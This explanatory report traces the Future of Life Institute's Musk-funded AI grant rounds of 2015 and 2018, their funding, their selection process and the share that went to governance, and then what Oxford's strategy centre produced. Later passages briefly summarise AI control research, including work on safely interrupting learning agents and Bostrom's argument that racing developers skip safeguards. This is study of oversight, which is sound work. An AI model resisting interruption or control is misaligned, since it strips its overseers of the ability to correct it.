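# Policy and strategy grants in the Future of Life Institute's Musk-funded rounds of 2015 and 2018

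## What were the two grant rounds, and who paid for them?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that a group of academics and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, above all from artificial intelligence (AI). Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million in January 2015, and FLI drew on that pledge to run two open competitions for AI research grants. It made 37 awards in 2015 and ten in 2018. Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 to the first round. Most of the winners were computer scientists working on how AI systems behave. A smaller group worked on AI governance, the study and making of laws, institutions, agreements and norms that guide how people build and use AI.

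### FLI and the Puerto Rico conference

FLI was less than a year old when Musk made his pledge, and it had almost no paid staff. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) quoted its description of itself as "volunteer-run". FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, wrote in its *2015 Annual Report* that nearly everyone there worked for free, and an unpaid board did most of the administration. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, mostly on first instalments of the new grants, so the $10 million pledge was more than three times that year's spending. Open Philanthropy thought the all-volunteer model kept costs low but was "somewhat risky", noting, for example, that FLI had no press professional for a grant round that drew a good deal of press.

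The pledge grew out of FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn alone paid for it, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute he had co-founded, helped organise it. The conference had 79 participants and no journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four long sessions, on the economic impact of AI, how and when researchers might create human-level AI, whether an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid, runaway rise in machine ability beyond the human level) was likely, and law and ethics. Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, as did Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford institute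 that studied the largest risks to humanity and closed in 2024.

The last morning covered law and ethics. The speakers and panel discussed liability for accidents, criminal uses of AI, and the legal framework for military and financial systems. The scientific organising committee consisted of an economist, a physicist and nine people from AI research and the AI industry. It had no lawyer or political scientist, which partly explains the mix of grants that followed.

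Anyone could apply to the competition, but about a third of the winners had attended the conference, before the competition existed. FLI's caption to the group photograph names 13 people who would lead winning projects six months later, including Bostrom, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Heather Roff, who spoke in the law session and won a grant on autonomous weapons.

FLI credits the conference with an open letter, a document on research priorities, and Musk's donation. The letter, which FLI published in January, argued that AI was advancing steadily, that its effect on society would grow, and that researchers should study how to make it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought. By the end of the year it had about 8,600 signatures.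 Its mildness probably helped, since researchers could sign it without taking a view on superintelligent machines or regulation.

### The pledge and what it was for

Musk announced the donation on 15 January 2015, ten days after the conference ended. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his response to leading AI researchers who were saying that safety mattered: "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M to support research". FLI likewise wrote in July that the researchers' agreement had moved him to act. This account is plausible, but it also suited FLI, which had organised the letter and had an interest in its success. Musk was already warning about AI in public, CSER already counted him among its advisers, and he had just spent a weekend discussing AI with the people who wrote the letter.

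FLI's request for proposals (RFP), a public call for researchers to compete for grants that serve a funder's stated aims, followed within days. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) used "keeping AI beneficial" to cover research in any discipline that made AI more robust or more useful to society, but not research that only made it more capable. Priority went to work that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". The examples came from computer science (how to prove that a system has the properties its designers wanted, how to keep control of it once it is running), law and ethics (who is liable for an autonomous system's mistakes, whether states should ban some autonomous weapons), economics (forecasts of the labour market, how a society with few jobs could flourish) and education. FLI also offered money to found a research centre, for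 which the only eligible subject was AI policy, including forecasting.

The programme therefore included governance from the start, but as the smaller part. FLI defined success in technical terms: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It expected to spend roughly 50 per cent of the money on computer science, 20 per cent on policy, 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics together, and 15 per cent on education, depending on the number and quality of applications. On the day of the pledge, CSER (2015) wrote that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Nobody appears to have argued that governance was unimportant. The people who drew up the agenda were mostly AI researchers who had written a letter to others in their field, and they expected most of the good applications to come from that field.

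FLI managed the peer review and then advised a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made the grants. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which holds the money and pays it out on the advice of the donor or someone the donor trusts. FLI's lists of winners therefore give an "amount recommended" for each project.

### Who else was paying

Hardly anyone else was then funding research on the long-term governance of AI. AI Impacts, a forecasting project that won one of the 2015 grants, reported in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) that FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, did nearly all the work on the dangers of superintelligent machines in 2014. Together they spent $1.75 million. MIRI did technical research, so spending on long-term strategy was limited to FHI's share, roughly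 half of the total. These figures exclude near-term AI policy, which more people worked on.

FHI, MIRI, FLI and Open Philanthropy all had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to do the most good with their money and careers. Many members had come to see AI as one of the gravest risks. FLI's founders spoke at the movement's conferences in the summer of 2015. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at FHI, helped FLI administer the first round and was a friend and former colleague of one of the staff who decided on Open Philanthropy's contribution. Open Philanthropy disclosed this relationship, along with other friendships and past jobs that linked its staff to applicants.

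Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It later became the largest funder of AI governance, but in early 2015 it was new to the subject. It named AI risk a priority cause in March, while FLI was already reviewing applications, and followed the round closely in case good proposals went unfunded.

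Open Philanthropy explained in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that two features of Musk's gift made that likely. He had capped his share of the first round at $6 million from the outset, and he required FLI to spend it evenly, $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project drew only on the first year's $2 million, so if FLI backed several short projects, it would use up the early money while part of the third year's share went unspent. In practice, FLI could spend the full $6 million only if every winning project ran for three years.

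Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round applications with their adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that FLI would have to turn away promising work. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. In late June they attended the review panel's meeting and settled on a grant of $1,186,000, enough to pay for every proposal the panel rated among the strongest. They also persuaded some applicants to spread shorter projects over more years so that Musk's money could fund them. Good Ventures dates the award to August, after FLI had announced the winners, and Open Philanthropy admitted to a "relatively significant misunderstanding" with FLI over the timing of the press release.

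Open Philanthropy contributed 17 or 18 per cent of the round. The figure is not exact because FLI's own totals differ. The total is $7.1 million in its annual report for 2015, $6.5 million on its current programme page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, and about $6.7 million if one adds up the amounts it recommended for each project. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy judged that the competition would have gone ahead without its money, and that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when it decided to give.

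Publicity at the time tended to credit Musk first. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names only him in its headline, though its text also credits Open Philanthropy. FLI's own headline was more accurate. It described an $11 million programme, which is Musk's pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant, rounded down.

### The timeline of the two rounds

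| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | January 2015 | 20 December 2017 |
| Initial proposals due | 1 March 2015 | 25 February 2018 |
| Full proposals due, by invitation | 17 May 2015 | 20 May 2018 |
| Announcement of the awards | 1 July 2015 | 25 July 2018 |
| Earliest start of projects | 1 September 2015 | 1 September 2018 |
| Applicants | about 300 | 181 |
| Awards | 37 | 10 |
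| Total that FLI announced | about $7 million | $2 million |
| Who paid | Musk (up to $6 million) and Open Philanthropy ($1,186,000) | Musk |

FLI planned the gap between the rounds. When it announced the 37 winners in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it said it would support them for up to three years and keep the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas then looked most promising. Three-year projects from the first round were due to end in the summer of 2018, just as the second round's projects began.

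FLI's second call, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), had a narrower subject. FLI reasoned that many more institutions and funders had entered the field since 2015, but that most of them worked on present systems or their near successors. It therefore asked only for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at every cognitive task. It now expected a split of about 70 per cent for computer science and neighbouring technical fields, and about 30 per cent for economics, law, ethics, sociology, policy, education and outreach together. This time it did not offer to found a centre. Governance research was still eligible, but with a smaller pot and no category of its own.

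Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that both rounds were "part of the original $10 million" that Musk had pledged. In its second call, FLI also described the 2018 round as the second in the programme announced in January 2015. The $2 million could still be mistaken for a new gift, because the announcement's title says "donated" and FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) thanks Musk for a generous donation that let the grants programme continue.

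Other donors supported FLI in 2018 but did not fund the ten awards. FLI thanked Tallinn, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Open Philanthropy, among others, for helping to fund its general work. Open Philanthropy had at some point also given FLI $100,000 in general support, mostly for organising and administering a call for technical research on AI risk.

The two competitions used at most $8 million of Musk's $10 million, with up to $6 million in 2015 and $2 million in 2018. FLI said in 2015 that $4 million was still to come, but the second round was half that size. Its announcements of the two rounds do not account for the other $2 million.

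## How were the grants chosen, and how much went to policy and strategy?

FLI chose both sets of grants by two-stage peer review. About 25 per cent of the money went to governance, counting only grants mainly about law, policy, weapons rules, international agreements or the strategy of governing AI. Including forecasting, economic effects, research ethics, risk analysis and policy conferences raises the share to about 35 per cent. Both figures depend heavily on one award, the $1.5 million that founded an Oxford-Cambridge strategy centre in 2015. Without it, the narrower figure falls to about 10 per cent of the remaining money.

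### How FLI picked the 2015 winners

Applicants to the 2015 round first sent only 300 to 1,000 words, a draft budget, the lead researcher's CV and short biographies of any collaborators, according to a notice in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. Most awards would fall between $100,000 and $500,000.

About 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million, nearly 17 times the $6 million that FLI then had to give. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, called the response "overwhelming", given the short notice and the unusual topic. By the end of March, FLI's reviewers had picked roughly the strongest quarter, some 75 teams, and FLI invited them to write full proposals. It funded 37 of them, about one in eight of the original applicants and one in two of those invited.

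The Future of Life Institute kept its reviewers' names confidential but later described them as highly qualified experts in AI, law and economics, most of them professors and a few from industry. Their expertise would cover a question such as who pays when a robot injures someone, but it would not obviously extend to political science or international relations, which study how states make and keep agreements. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers learned that some applicants were worried about the make-up of the review panel, though possibly for reasons unrelated to policy.

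Open Philanthropy had inside knowledge of the selection process because it was deciding how much money to add. After the first stage, FLI asked it for a rough figure so that FLI would know how many teams to invite to the second. FLI also gave it an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of reviewers. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the proposals themselves. They thought the field was strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the estimate had implied. They attributed the difference to FLI's two roles, as a partner who needed to be frank about weak proposals and a fundraiser who wanted the proposals to look good.

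At the panel's final meeting, Open Philanthropy's representatives focused on proposals near the funding cutoff. They were satisfied that the panel had judged proposals on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the small existing group of AI safety researchers.

Open Philanthropy could not publish the rejected proposals, so an outsider cannot count how many of the 300 concerned policy or compare the success rates of policy and technical proposals. The only evidence is the rules and the list of winners.

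### What the 2015 rules meant for policy bids

Most applicants sought project grants, which funded individuals or small teams. FLI reserved its centre grants for policy, so large policy bids competed only with each other. FLI made one centre grant, to Bostrom at Oxford, which was about ten times the average of the other 36 awards.

Everyone else working on policy had to compete with computer scientists for smaller sums. FLI expected half the money to go to computer science, and although this was not a quota, it gave reviewers and applicants an idea of what a normal result would look like. FLI's published list of winners also included four awards, totaling $448,807, under a separate heading for conferences and education. Two of these, to Wendell Wallach at Yale and Moshe Vardi at Rice University, paid for meetings on policy. The other two paid for training in reasoning skills.

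Although the call had mentioned awards of $100,000 to $500,000, FLI told the finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win. The AI experts who had reviewed the first stage had suggested this, and FLI wanted to lower the average award so it could support more projects. Open Philanthropy thought FLI had explained the change poorly. Several applicants told its staff that they were thinking of withdrawing because a long proposal was no longer worth the effort for so little money. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the stages, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was part of the reason.

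It linked this loss to a shortage of projects on deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, and did not mention policy. A low ceiling should have hurt policy research less because it is cheaper than laboratory work. A philosopher or lawyer mostly needs time, some travel and perhaps an assistant. The grants fit this expectation only loosely. Of the ten policy and strategy grants outside the centre, on the broad count, three were below $100,000 and one was exactly $100,000. Their average was about $117,000, against roughly $155,000 for the 26 remaining awards.

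Small grants limited what policy researchers could do. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, explained that her $49,310 grant, together with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for one part-time researcher for a year, until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. Grace was nonetheless pleased and wrote that the project no longer urgently needed support.

FLI also set a 15 per cent cap on overheads, the charge an institution adds to a grant for shared costs such as buildings and administration. US universities usually charge the federal government far more, so professors had to ask their universities for an exception, and some applicants did not know when to ask or whether they needed to. Researchers at small charities had less to negotiate. Three of the ten smaller policy grants went through non-profits outside the universities: the Centre for Effective Altruism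 in Oxford, MIRI, and Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that handles money for other groups. The cap probably helped such applicants, although they may have won for other reasons.

Musk required FLI to spend his money evenly from year to year, which mattered most for short projects. Grace's grant covered one year, so all of it would have come out of the first year's $2 million. Vardi's project was also short, a one-day meeting. The centre suited the condition well because it would cost $500,000 a year for three years, a quarter of Musk's money for each year. FLI could use Open Philanthropy's contribution for projects of any length, so the shorter policy grants probably depended on it more than the centre did.

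### The 2018 round

The 2018 call's narrower subject shaped its policy grants more than any rule about money did. Each proposal had to deal with artificial general intelligence directly, or explain clearly why the work was a necessary step towards making it safe. Projects like two of the 2015 winners, on autonomous weapons and on liability for harm, would have struggled to meet that test, because the problems they addressed could arise with much less capable machines. None of the ten 2018 winners was about either subject.

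FLI also based its list of suggested topics on advice from technical AI safety researchers. The call invited proposals on other topics, but governance researchers had to make the case for theirs without help from the list. FLI promised to invite at most one full proposal from each lead researcher or "closely associated group of applicants". Because there were only a handful of governance groups, this limit would have kept the number of full governance proposals low.

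Other conditions may have favoured policy and strategy research. FLI wanted its money to complement conventional funding, and it warned that good candidates for US National Science Foundation grants would generally not be good candidates for its own. Conventional funders could plausibly have passed over research on how to govern a technology that did not yet exist. FLI kept the 15 per cent cap on overheads, but now offered to put applicants in touch with organisations that could administer a grant if their own institution objected to the cap. Awards could range from about $50,000 to $400,000, and the call did not repeat the earlier advice to stay under $100,000.

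Competition was stiffer in 2018 than in 2015. *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2018, puts the sum requested at $47 million. Ten of the 181 applicants won grants, and FLI gave about 4% of the money requested, compared with about 7% in 2015.

The two largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Programme and a mathematical project by Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University. That amount equals $240,000 plus 15 per cent, so the panel may have capped its largest awards at $240,000 before overheads. The call allowed the panel to adjust budgets.

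### The policy and strategy grants

The table lists every grant in the two rounds that falls within either count. The amounts are those that FLI recommended.

| Round | Lead investigator | Institution | Project | Amount | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | $1,500,000 | Narrow |
| 2015 | Heather Roff | University of Denver | Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control | $136,918 | Narrow |
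| 2015 | Peter Asaro | The New School | Liability and regulation for autonomous systems | $116,974 | Narrow |
| 2015 | Michael Wellman | University of Michigan | How AI could destabilise financial markets | $200,000 | Broad |
| 2015 | Wendell Wallach | Yale University | Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines | $180,000 | Broad |
| 2015 | Michael Wooldridge | University of Oxford | Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research | $125,000 | Broad |
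| 2015 | Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism | Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety | $119,670 | Broad |
| 2015 | Seth Baum | Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence | $100,000 | Broad |
| 2015 | Michael Webb | Stanford University | Optimal Transition to the AI Economy | $76,318 | Broad |
| 2015 | Moshe Vardi | Rice University | Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work | $69,000 | Broad |
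| 2015 | Katja Grace | MIRI | AI Impacts | $49,310 | Broad |
| 2018 | Allan Dafoe | Yale University | Governance of AI Programme | $276,000 | Narrow |
| 2018 | The Anh Han | Teesside University | Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race | $224,747 | Narrow |

Baum ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank. FLI listed his institution as Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, but GCRI's *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project* announced the award as GCRI's own. Wallach's grant was for workshops that the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, was to convene. Accounts of the code of ethics often name Paula Boddington, a philosopher who worked on it, but FLI's records list Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, as the investigator. The University of Oxford's *Who are we* lists both, along with the philosopher Peter Millican.

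The three narrow grants of 2015 are easy to classify. Bostrom's centre was to study strategy and policy. Roff was to study meaningful human control, the idea that people must know enough about a weapon's use of force, and keep enough power over it, to be responsible for it. Asaro was to study the legal problems of machines that act without supervision and to recommend regulation. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI* puts his award at $116,974.

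The two 2018 grants also belong in the narrow count. In the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, Dafoe's team proposed studying Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, and ways of verifying international agreements. Han proposed using mathematical models of a race between AI developers to address a policy question, namely which rewards and penalties would make the developers keep a safety agreement.

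Some of the grants in the broad count nearly belong in the narrow one. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence* describes Baum's plan to map the steps by which people might build a machine much cleverer than themselves, and to estimate how likely each step was and how much a government safety requirement would help. The project was risk analysis, but it included a policy question. Cotton-Barratt wanted to know how to divide effort between near and distant dangers, and the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* promises advice to policymakers as well as funders. Moving both grants to the narrow count would raise it from 25 to 28 per cent of the 2015 money.

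Two projects on economics raise a different difficulty. Webb's is plainly about policy in a wide sense. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy* starts from the problem that automation may call for more redistribution just as the number of people who can be taxed to pay for it shrinks. Wellman's could as easily count as computer science. The Future of Life Institute's *Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System* opens with the 2008 crash and the role of information in financial panics. The broad count includes Wellman's project because its subject is harm to the economy. Without it, the broad share for 2015 would drop from 38 to 35 per cent.

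The word "ethics" needs the most care, because it covered quite different work in 2015. The broad count includes the Future of Life Institute's *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research* because it concerns the conduct of researchers. Both counts exclude the project by Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University, which was technical research aimed at building a machine that could make plausible moral judgements. Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, also used the phrase "meaningful human control" in his proposal, but he was designing a way for an AI system to predict what a human operator would have chosen.

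The borderline case in 2018 is José Hernández-Orallo's $220,000 project at Cambridge on types of artificial general intelligence and their risks. Both counts exclude it because its main question was how to define and measure generality in a machine. Counting it as risk analysis would raise the 2018 broad share from 25 to 36 per cent.

### What share of the money went to governance

Taking the totals that FLI announced, $7 million for 2015 and $2 million for 2018, the counts come out as follows.

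| | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 grants, $1,753,892 (25%) | 11 grants, $2,673,190 (38%) |
| 2018 | 2 grants, $500,747 (25%) | 2 grants, $500,747 (25%) |
| Both rounds | 5 grants, $2,254,639 (25%) | 13 grants, $3,173,937 (35%) |
| Both rounds, leaving out Bostrom's centre | 4 grants, $754,639 (10% of the other $7.5 million) | 12 grants, $1,673,937 (22% of the other $7.5 million) |

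The narrow share was the same in both rounds, partly by coincidence. In 2015 it came from three of the 37 grants, one very large and two small. In 2018, when no centre grant was on offer, it came from two of the ten grants, both of ordinary size, so a larger proportion of grants went to governance projects.

FLI's spending on policy and related fields was close to its plans in both rounds. In 2015 it expected policy, law, ethics and economics to receive 35 per cent, and the broad count is 38 per cent. It expected education to receive 15 per cent, but the two training grants came to about 3 per cent, and most of the difference went to computer science. For 2018 FLI expected 30 per cent to go to everything outside computer science and neighbouring technical fields. Dafoe's and Han's grants made up 25 per cent, or 29 per cent with the grant for James Miller's guide to utility functions, which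 are economists' mathematical descriptions of preferences.

Most of the governance money also went to a few people and organisations. GovAI, the research group that grew out of the Oxford-Cambridge centre, began as Dafoe's programme. His 2018 grant and Bostrom's 2015 grant make up 79 per cent of the narrow count for the two rounds combined. On the broad count for 2015, 62 per cent went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MIRI, and FHI and its Cambridge partner. Open Philanthropy disclosed that five applicants had worked at FHI or were research associates there. The field was so small that a fair panel might well have chosen the same people, but the competition brought fewer newcomers into governance than one would expect from its 37 awards.

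### How much depends on the Oxford-Cambridge centre

Bostrom's award makes up 86 per cent of the narrow count for 2015, and it was not purely for governance. The University of Oxford announced it as a £1 million grant for "policy and technical research into the development of machine intelligence". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *1 million grant for research into long term impact* used the same words and also printed the abstract from the application. In the abstract, the applicants promised to study the long-term effects of AI, the strategic implications of systems that exceed human abilities in most areas, and the policy responses that could best reduce the risks, but they did not mention technical research.

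The abstract better reflects what FLI thought it was funding, since FLI had restricted centre grants to policy, but the announcements may better reflect how the institutes expected to use the money. FHI employed people who did technical work, and an institute that hires researchers on one grant does not always divide their time by subject.

Each tenth of the centre's budget that went to technical research would reduce the narrow share for 2015 by $150,000, or about two percentage points. If half of the budget went to technical research, the narrow share would be 14 per cent. If none of the budget counted as governance, only Roff's and Asaro's grants would remain, at less than 4 per cent of the $7 million. Saying that FLI gave a quarter of the money to governance therefore assumes that everything the centre did was governance.

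### Why the totals differ

FLI's differing totals for the 2015 round probably measure different things. Musk and Open Philanthropy together made up to $7,186,000 available, which is close to the "about $7 million" that FLI announced. *And the winners are* (Tegmark, 2015) presented the announced figure as a sum that FLI planned to award over the following three years. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) then described it as an amount awarded.

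The individual recommendations add up to only about $6.7 million, nearly $500,000 less than the money available. Musk's condition that the money be spent evenly may explain much of the gap, since Grace's grant, for one, lasted a single year. Open Philanthropy's money and the lengthening of some projects reduced the problem but may not have removed it.

The lowest figure, the $6.5 million on FLI's current programme page, may be what the 37 teams eventually received. FLI's 2018 call said that a committee would review each multi-year grant annually and was likely to end some early and reduce others. Grantees from 2015 also had to report every year. If FLI ended or reduced some of their grants too, that could explain a total 3 per cent below the recommendations, though this is an inference from the rules. The choice of total makes little difference to the shares. The narrow count for 2015 is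 25 per cent of $7 million or 27 per cent of $6.5 million, and the broad count is 38 or 41 per cent.

For 2018 the figures agree almost exactly. The ten recommended grants that Conn listed add up to $2,000,036. FLI still planned to check the recipients after announcing them and to review multi-year grants annually, so the teams may have received somewhat less than $2 million.

### The part of the pledge that the rounds did not use

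The $2 million gap between the grants and Musk's pledge is a minimum, because FLI probably did not spend his full $6 million in the first round. The following figures subtract Open Philanthropy's contribution from each version of the 2015 total, assuming that all of the contribution went to awards.

| Total for 2015 | Musk's part in 2015 | Musk's part in both rounds | Left of the $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
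| $7.0 million (announced) | $5.8 million | $7.8 million | $2.2 million |
| $6.7 million (sum of recommendations) | $5.5 million | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $6.5 million (current programme page) | $5.3 million | $7.3 million | $2.7 million |

Somewhere between $2 million and $2.7 million is therefore missing from the record of the two competitions.

FLI may have spent some of the rest on conferences, outreach and its own running costs, but its 2018 spending on these could explain at most about a third of the missing sum. According to its annual report, FLI spent $3 million that year, and 75 per cent of it, about $2.25 million, went to research projects, mostly the ten new ones, with some payments still going to first-round teams. Everything else cost about $750,000, and other donors were also supporting FLI's general work. The $100,000 from Open Philanthropy also suggests that Musk's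 money did not cover all the administration. Spending in 2016 and 2017 could account for part of the gap, since FLI held a large conference at Asilomar in California in early 2017.

Tax filings are a poor way to trace the rest. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made the grants from its donor-advised fund, files one return for all its accounts, and the return's list of recipients does not show which donor's money paid for each grant. If Musk paid directly into the fund, FLI's own return need not show the gift as income either.

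A simpler explanation is that Musk paid in instalments and never paid the last one. He had insisted on yearly spending in the first round, and the wording of FLI's 2018 thanks to him fits a new payment better than money FLI already had. No figure in the 2018 report confirms this, and FLI could have written the same sentence about money it had held since 2015.

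## What did the Oxford-Cambridge strategy centre do with the largest grant?

The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC) mostly added staff, workshops and papers to two existing institutions, FHI in Oxford and CSER in Cambridge. FHI hired two research fellows for it in 2016, one in policy and one in machine learning. The policy fellow led SAIRC's best-documented work, a 2018 report on how people and governments might misuse AI. Another group linked to SAIRC studied the international politics of AI and grew into GovAI, whose director won his own FLI grant in 2018. Open Philanthropy and others also supported this work. GovAI later left Oxford.

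### What the proposal promised

According to Bostrom's summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the centre would develop policies for governments, industry leaders and others to enact. Policy had often come after earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, and Bostrom thought this had created catastrophic risks. Safety strategies might take decades to put into practice, so researchers had to develop them before anyone built a broadly superhuman machine. He wanted to "formulate, analyze, and test" regulation for a technology that did not yet exist.

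SAIRC's researchers could not test rules on machines that nobody had built. Their "strategy research" instead consisted of comparing AI with the atomic bomb, building mathematical models, planning exercises in which experts would work through scenarios, and reasoning from assumptions about what such machines could do.

Neither university said how FHI and CSER would divide their £1 million. Most of it probably went to Oxford, because Bostrom led the project and directed SAIRC, and FHI employed both research fellows. CSER's part is clearest in the joint events. It worked with FHI on a four-day workshop in 2016 about policies for responsible AI development, and its researcher Shahar Avin co-chaired the 2017 workshop that led to the report on misuse.

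Cambridge was also setting up a separate centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, listed CFI among SAIRC's ongoing projects and expected it to "greatly leverage" SAIRC's work. But CFI should not count as a result of the grant. CSER developed the proposal for CFI, and SAIRC can have had little research to show when CFI won its money, since the Future of Life Institute's news release about CFI's funding describes SAIRC as "recently funded" too.

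### The people and the first projects

FHI started recruiting at the end of 2015. One notice, *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), advertised for a technical researcher to work on the control problem, which is how to make a very capable AI system do what its designers intend. It also advertised a SAIRC post for someone who could assess the social, economic and strategic effects of AI.

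In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute announced two SAIRC appointments. Miles Brundage, a doctoral student at Arizona State University, became Policy Research Fellow, and Jan Leike, a computer scientist, became Machine Learning Research Fellow. Brundage planned to model the effects of different AI policies and to organise a scenario-planning workshop. His subjects included international governance and the use of AI for "malicious or oppressive purposes".

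The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, dates Brundage's employment from 25 July 2016 to 18 August 2018. He started almost eleven months after the earliest start date for FLI's grants and left in the summer when its three-year grants were due to end. These dates fit a post that depended on the grant, but FHI may have had other money for it.

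Leike's work was technical. He studied what a learning system should do when its reward signal becomes rare or disappears, and how such systems respond when the reward changes. Since one of SAIRC's two fellows did no obvious governance research, not all of the $1.5 million should count as governance money. But the governance share was probably more than half, because Leike had moved to DeepMind by the end of 2016, although he remained an FHI research associate.

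When Oxford announced the grant, it predicted that the money would make the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. FHI grew by a third in 2016, to around 24 people including associates and support staff, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. But the new staff also included a biotechnology specialist, two philosophers and an administrator. FHI raised £1.4 million in new pledges that year, more than the whole SAIRC award, so the grant explains only part of the growth.

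By September 2016, Kumar counted three SAIRC publications, two workshops and eight ongoing projects. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had drafted a paper on lessons from the development of the atomic bomb and was studying AI arms races. His early results suggested that rational competitors might have strong reasons to avoid a reckless race. Other researchers were writing about information hazards (knowledge that could do harm if it spread) and "warning shots" (smaller incidents that might alert the world to a larger danger).

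The list also included work on the control problem. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, one of the three publications, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI studied how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning system without changing what it learned. Armstrong held a fellowship under a separate programme, the Alexander Tamas Initiative. SAIRC may have paid for some of his time or travel, but Kumar's list does not show that the paper depended on that support.

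Three publications is a modest number for the largest grant in the round. According to the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), all the grantees together published more than 40 academic works within about a year and a half of the awards. But SAIRC had spent much of its first year recruiting, and its most substantial publications came later.

### Should AI developers share their work?

The first item on Kumar's list was *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper that Bostrom finished in April 2016. Bostrom (2016) asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers released more of their code and research. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code promptly and writing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Google, Facebook and other companies already did a lot of this.

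Bostrom thought more openness was mostly good in the short term, because more people could use existing software at little extra cost. The effect on later progress was harder to predict. Companies might invest less in research if rivals could copy it, but openness would also reduce duplicated work and help laboratories recruit researchers who wanted to publish. He tentatively concluded that a laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress.

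The paper was mainly about the longer term, when developers might be close to building machines far more capable than people. In the journal version, Bostrom (2017) judged openness by its effect on the control problem and on what he called the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people or institutions with such machines use them for the common good.

Bostrom argued that openness would make the control problem harder by narrowing the gap between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in computing power and data. If a safety method takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works, a developer who is a year ahead can wait and still be first, but one who is a month ahead would lose the lead. The same is true of a safety measure that makes a system a hundred times slower. The more competitors are near the front, the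 more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Bostrom found an argument for the other side in the political problem. If many developers have similar abilities, a small group is less likely to capture all the benefits. He quoted Musk, who had given this as a reason for co-founding the AI laboratory OpenAI and wanted to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Musk's money was supporting an institute whose director doubted part of the case for OpenAI.

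Bostrom accepted that openness would spread power more widely, but he thought this had its own dangers. If some future technology made attack much easier than defence and many independent groups had it, one of them would probably use it eventually, by accident or on purpose. This might be easier to prevent in a world with fewer powerful actors. He judged that, for reducing the risk of a permanent catastrophe, closer competition was on balance bad for both problems.

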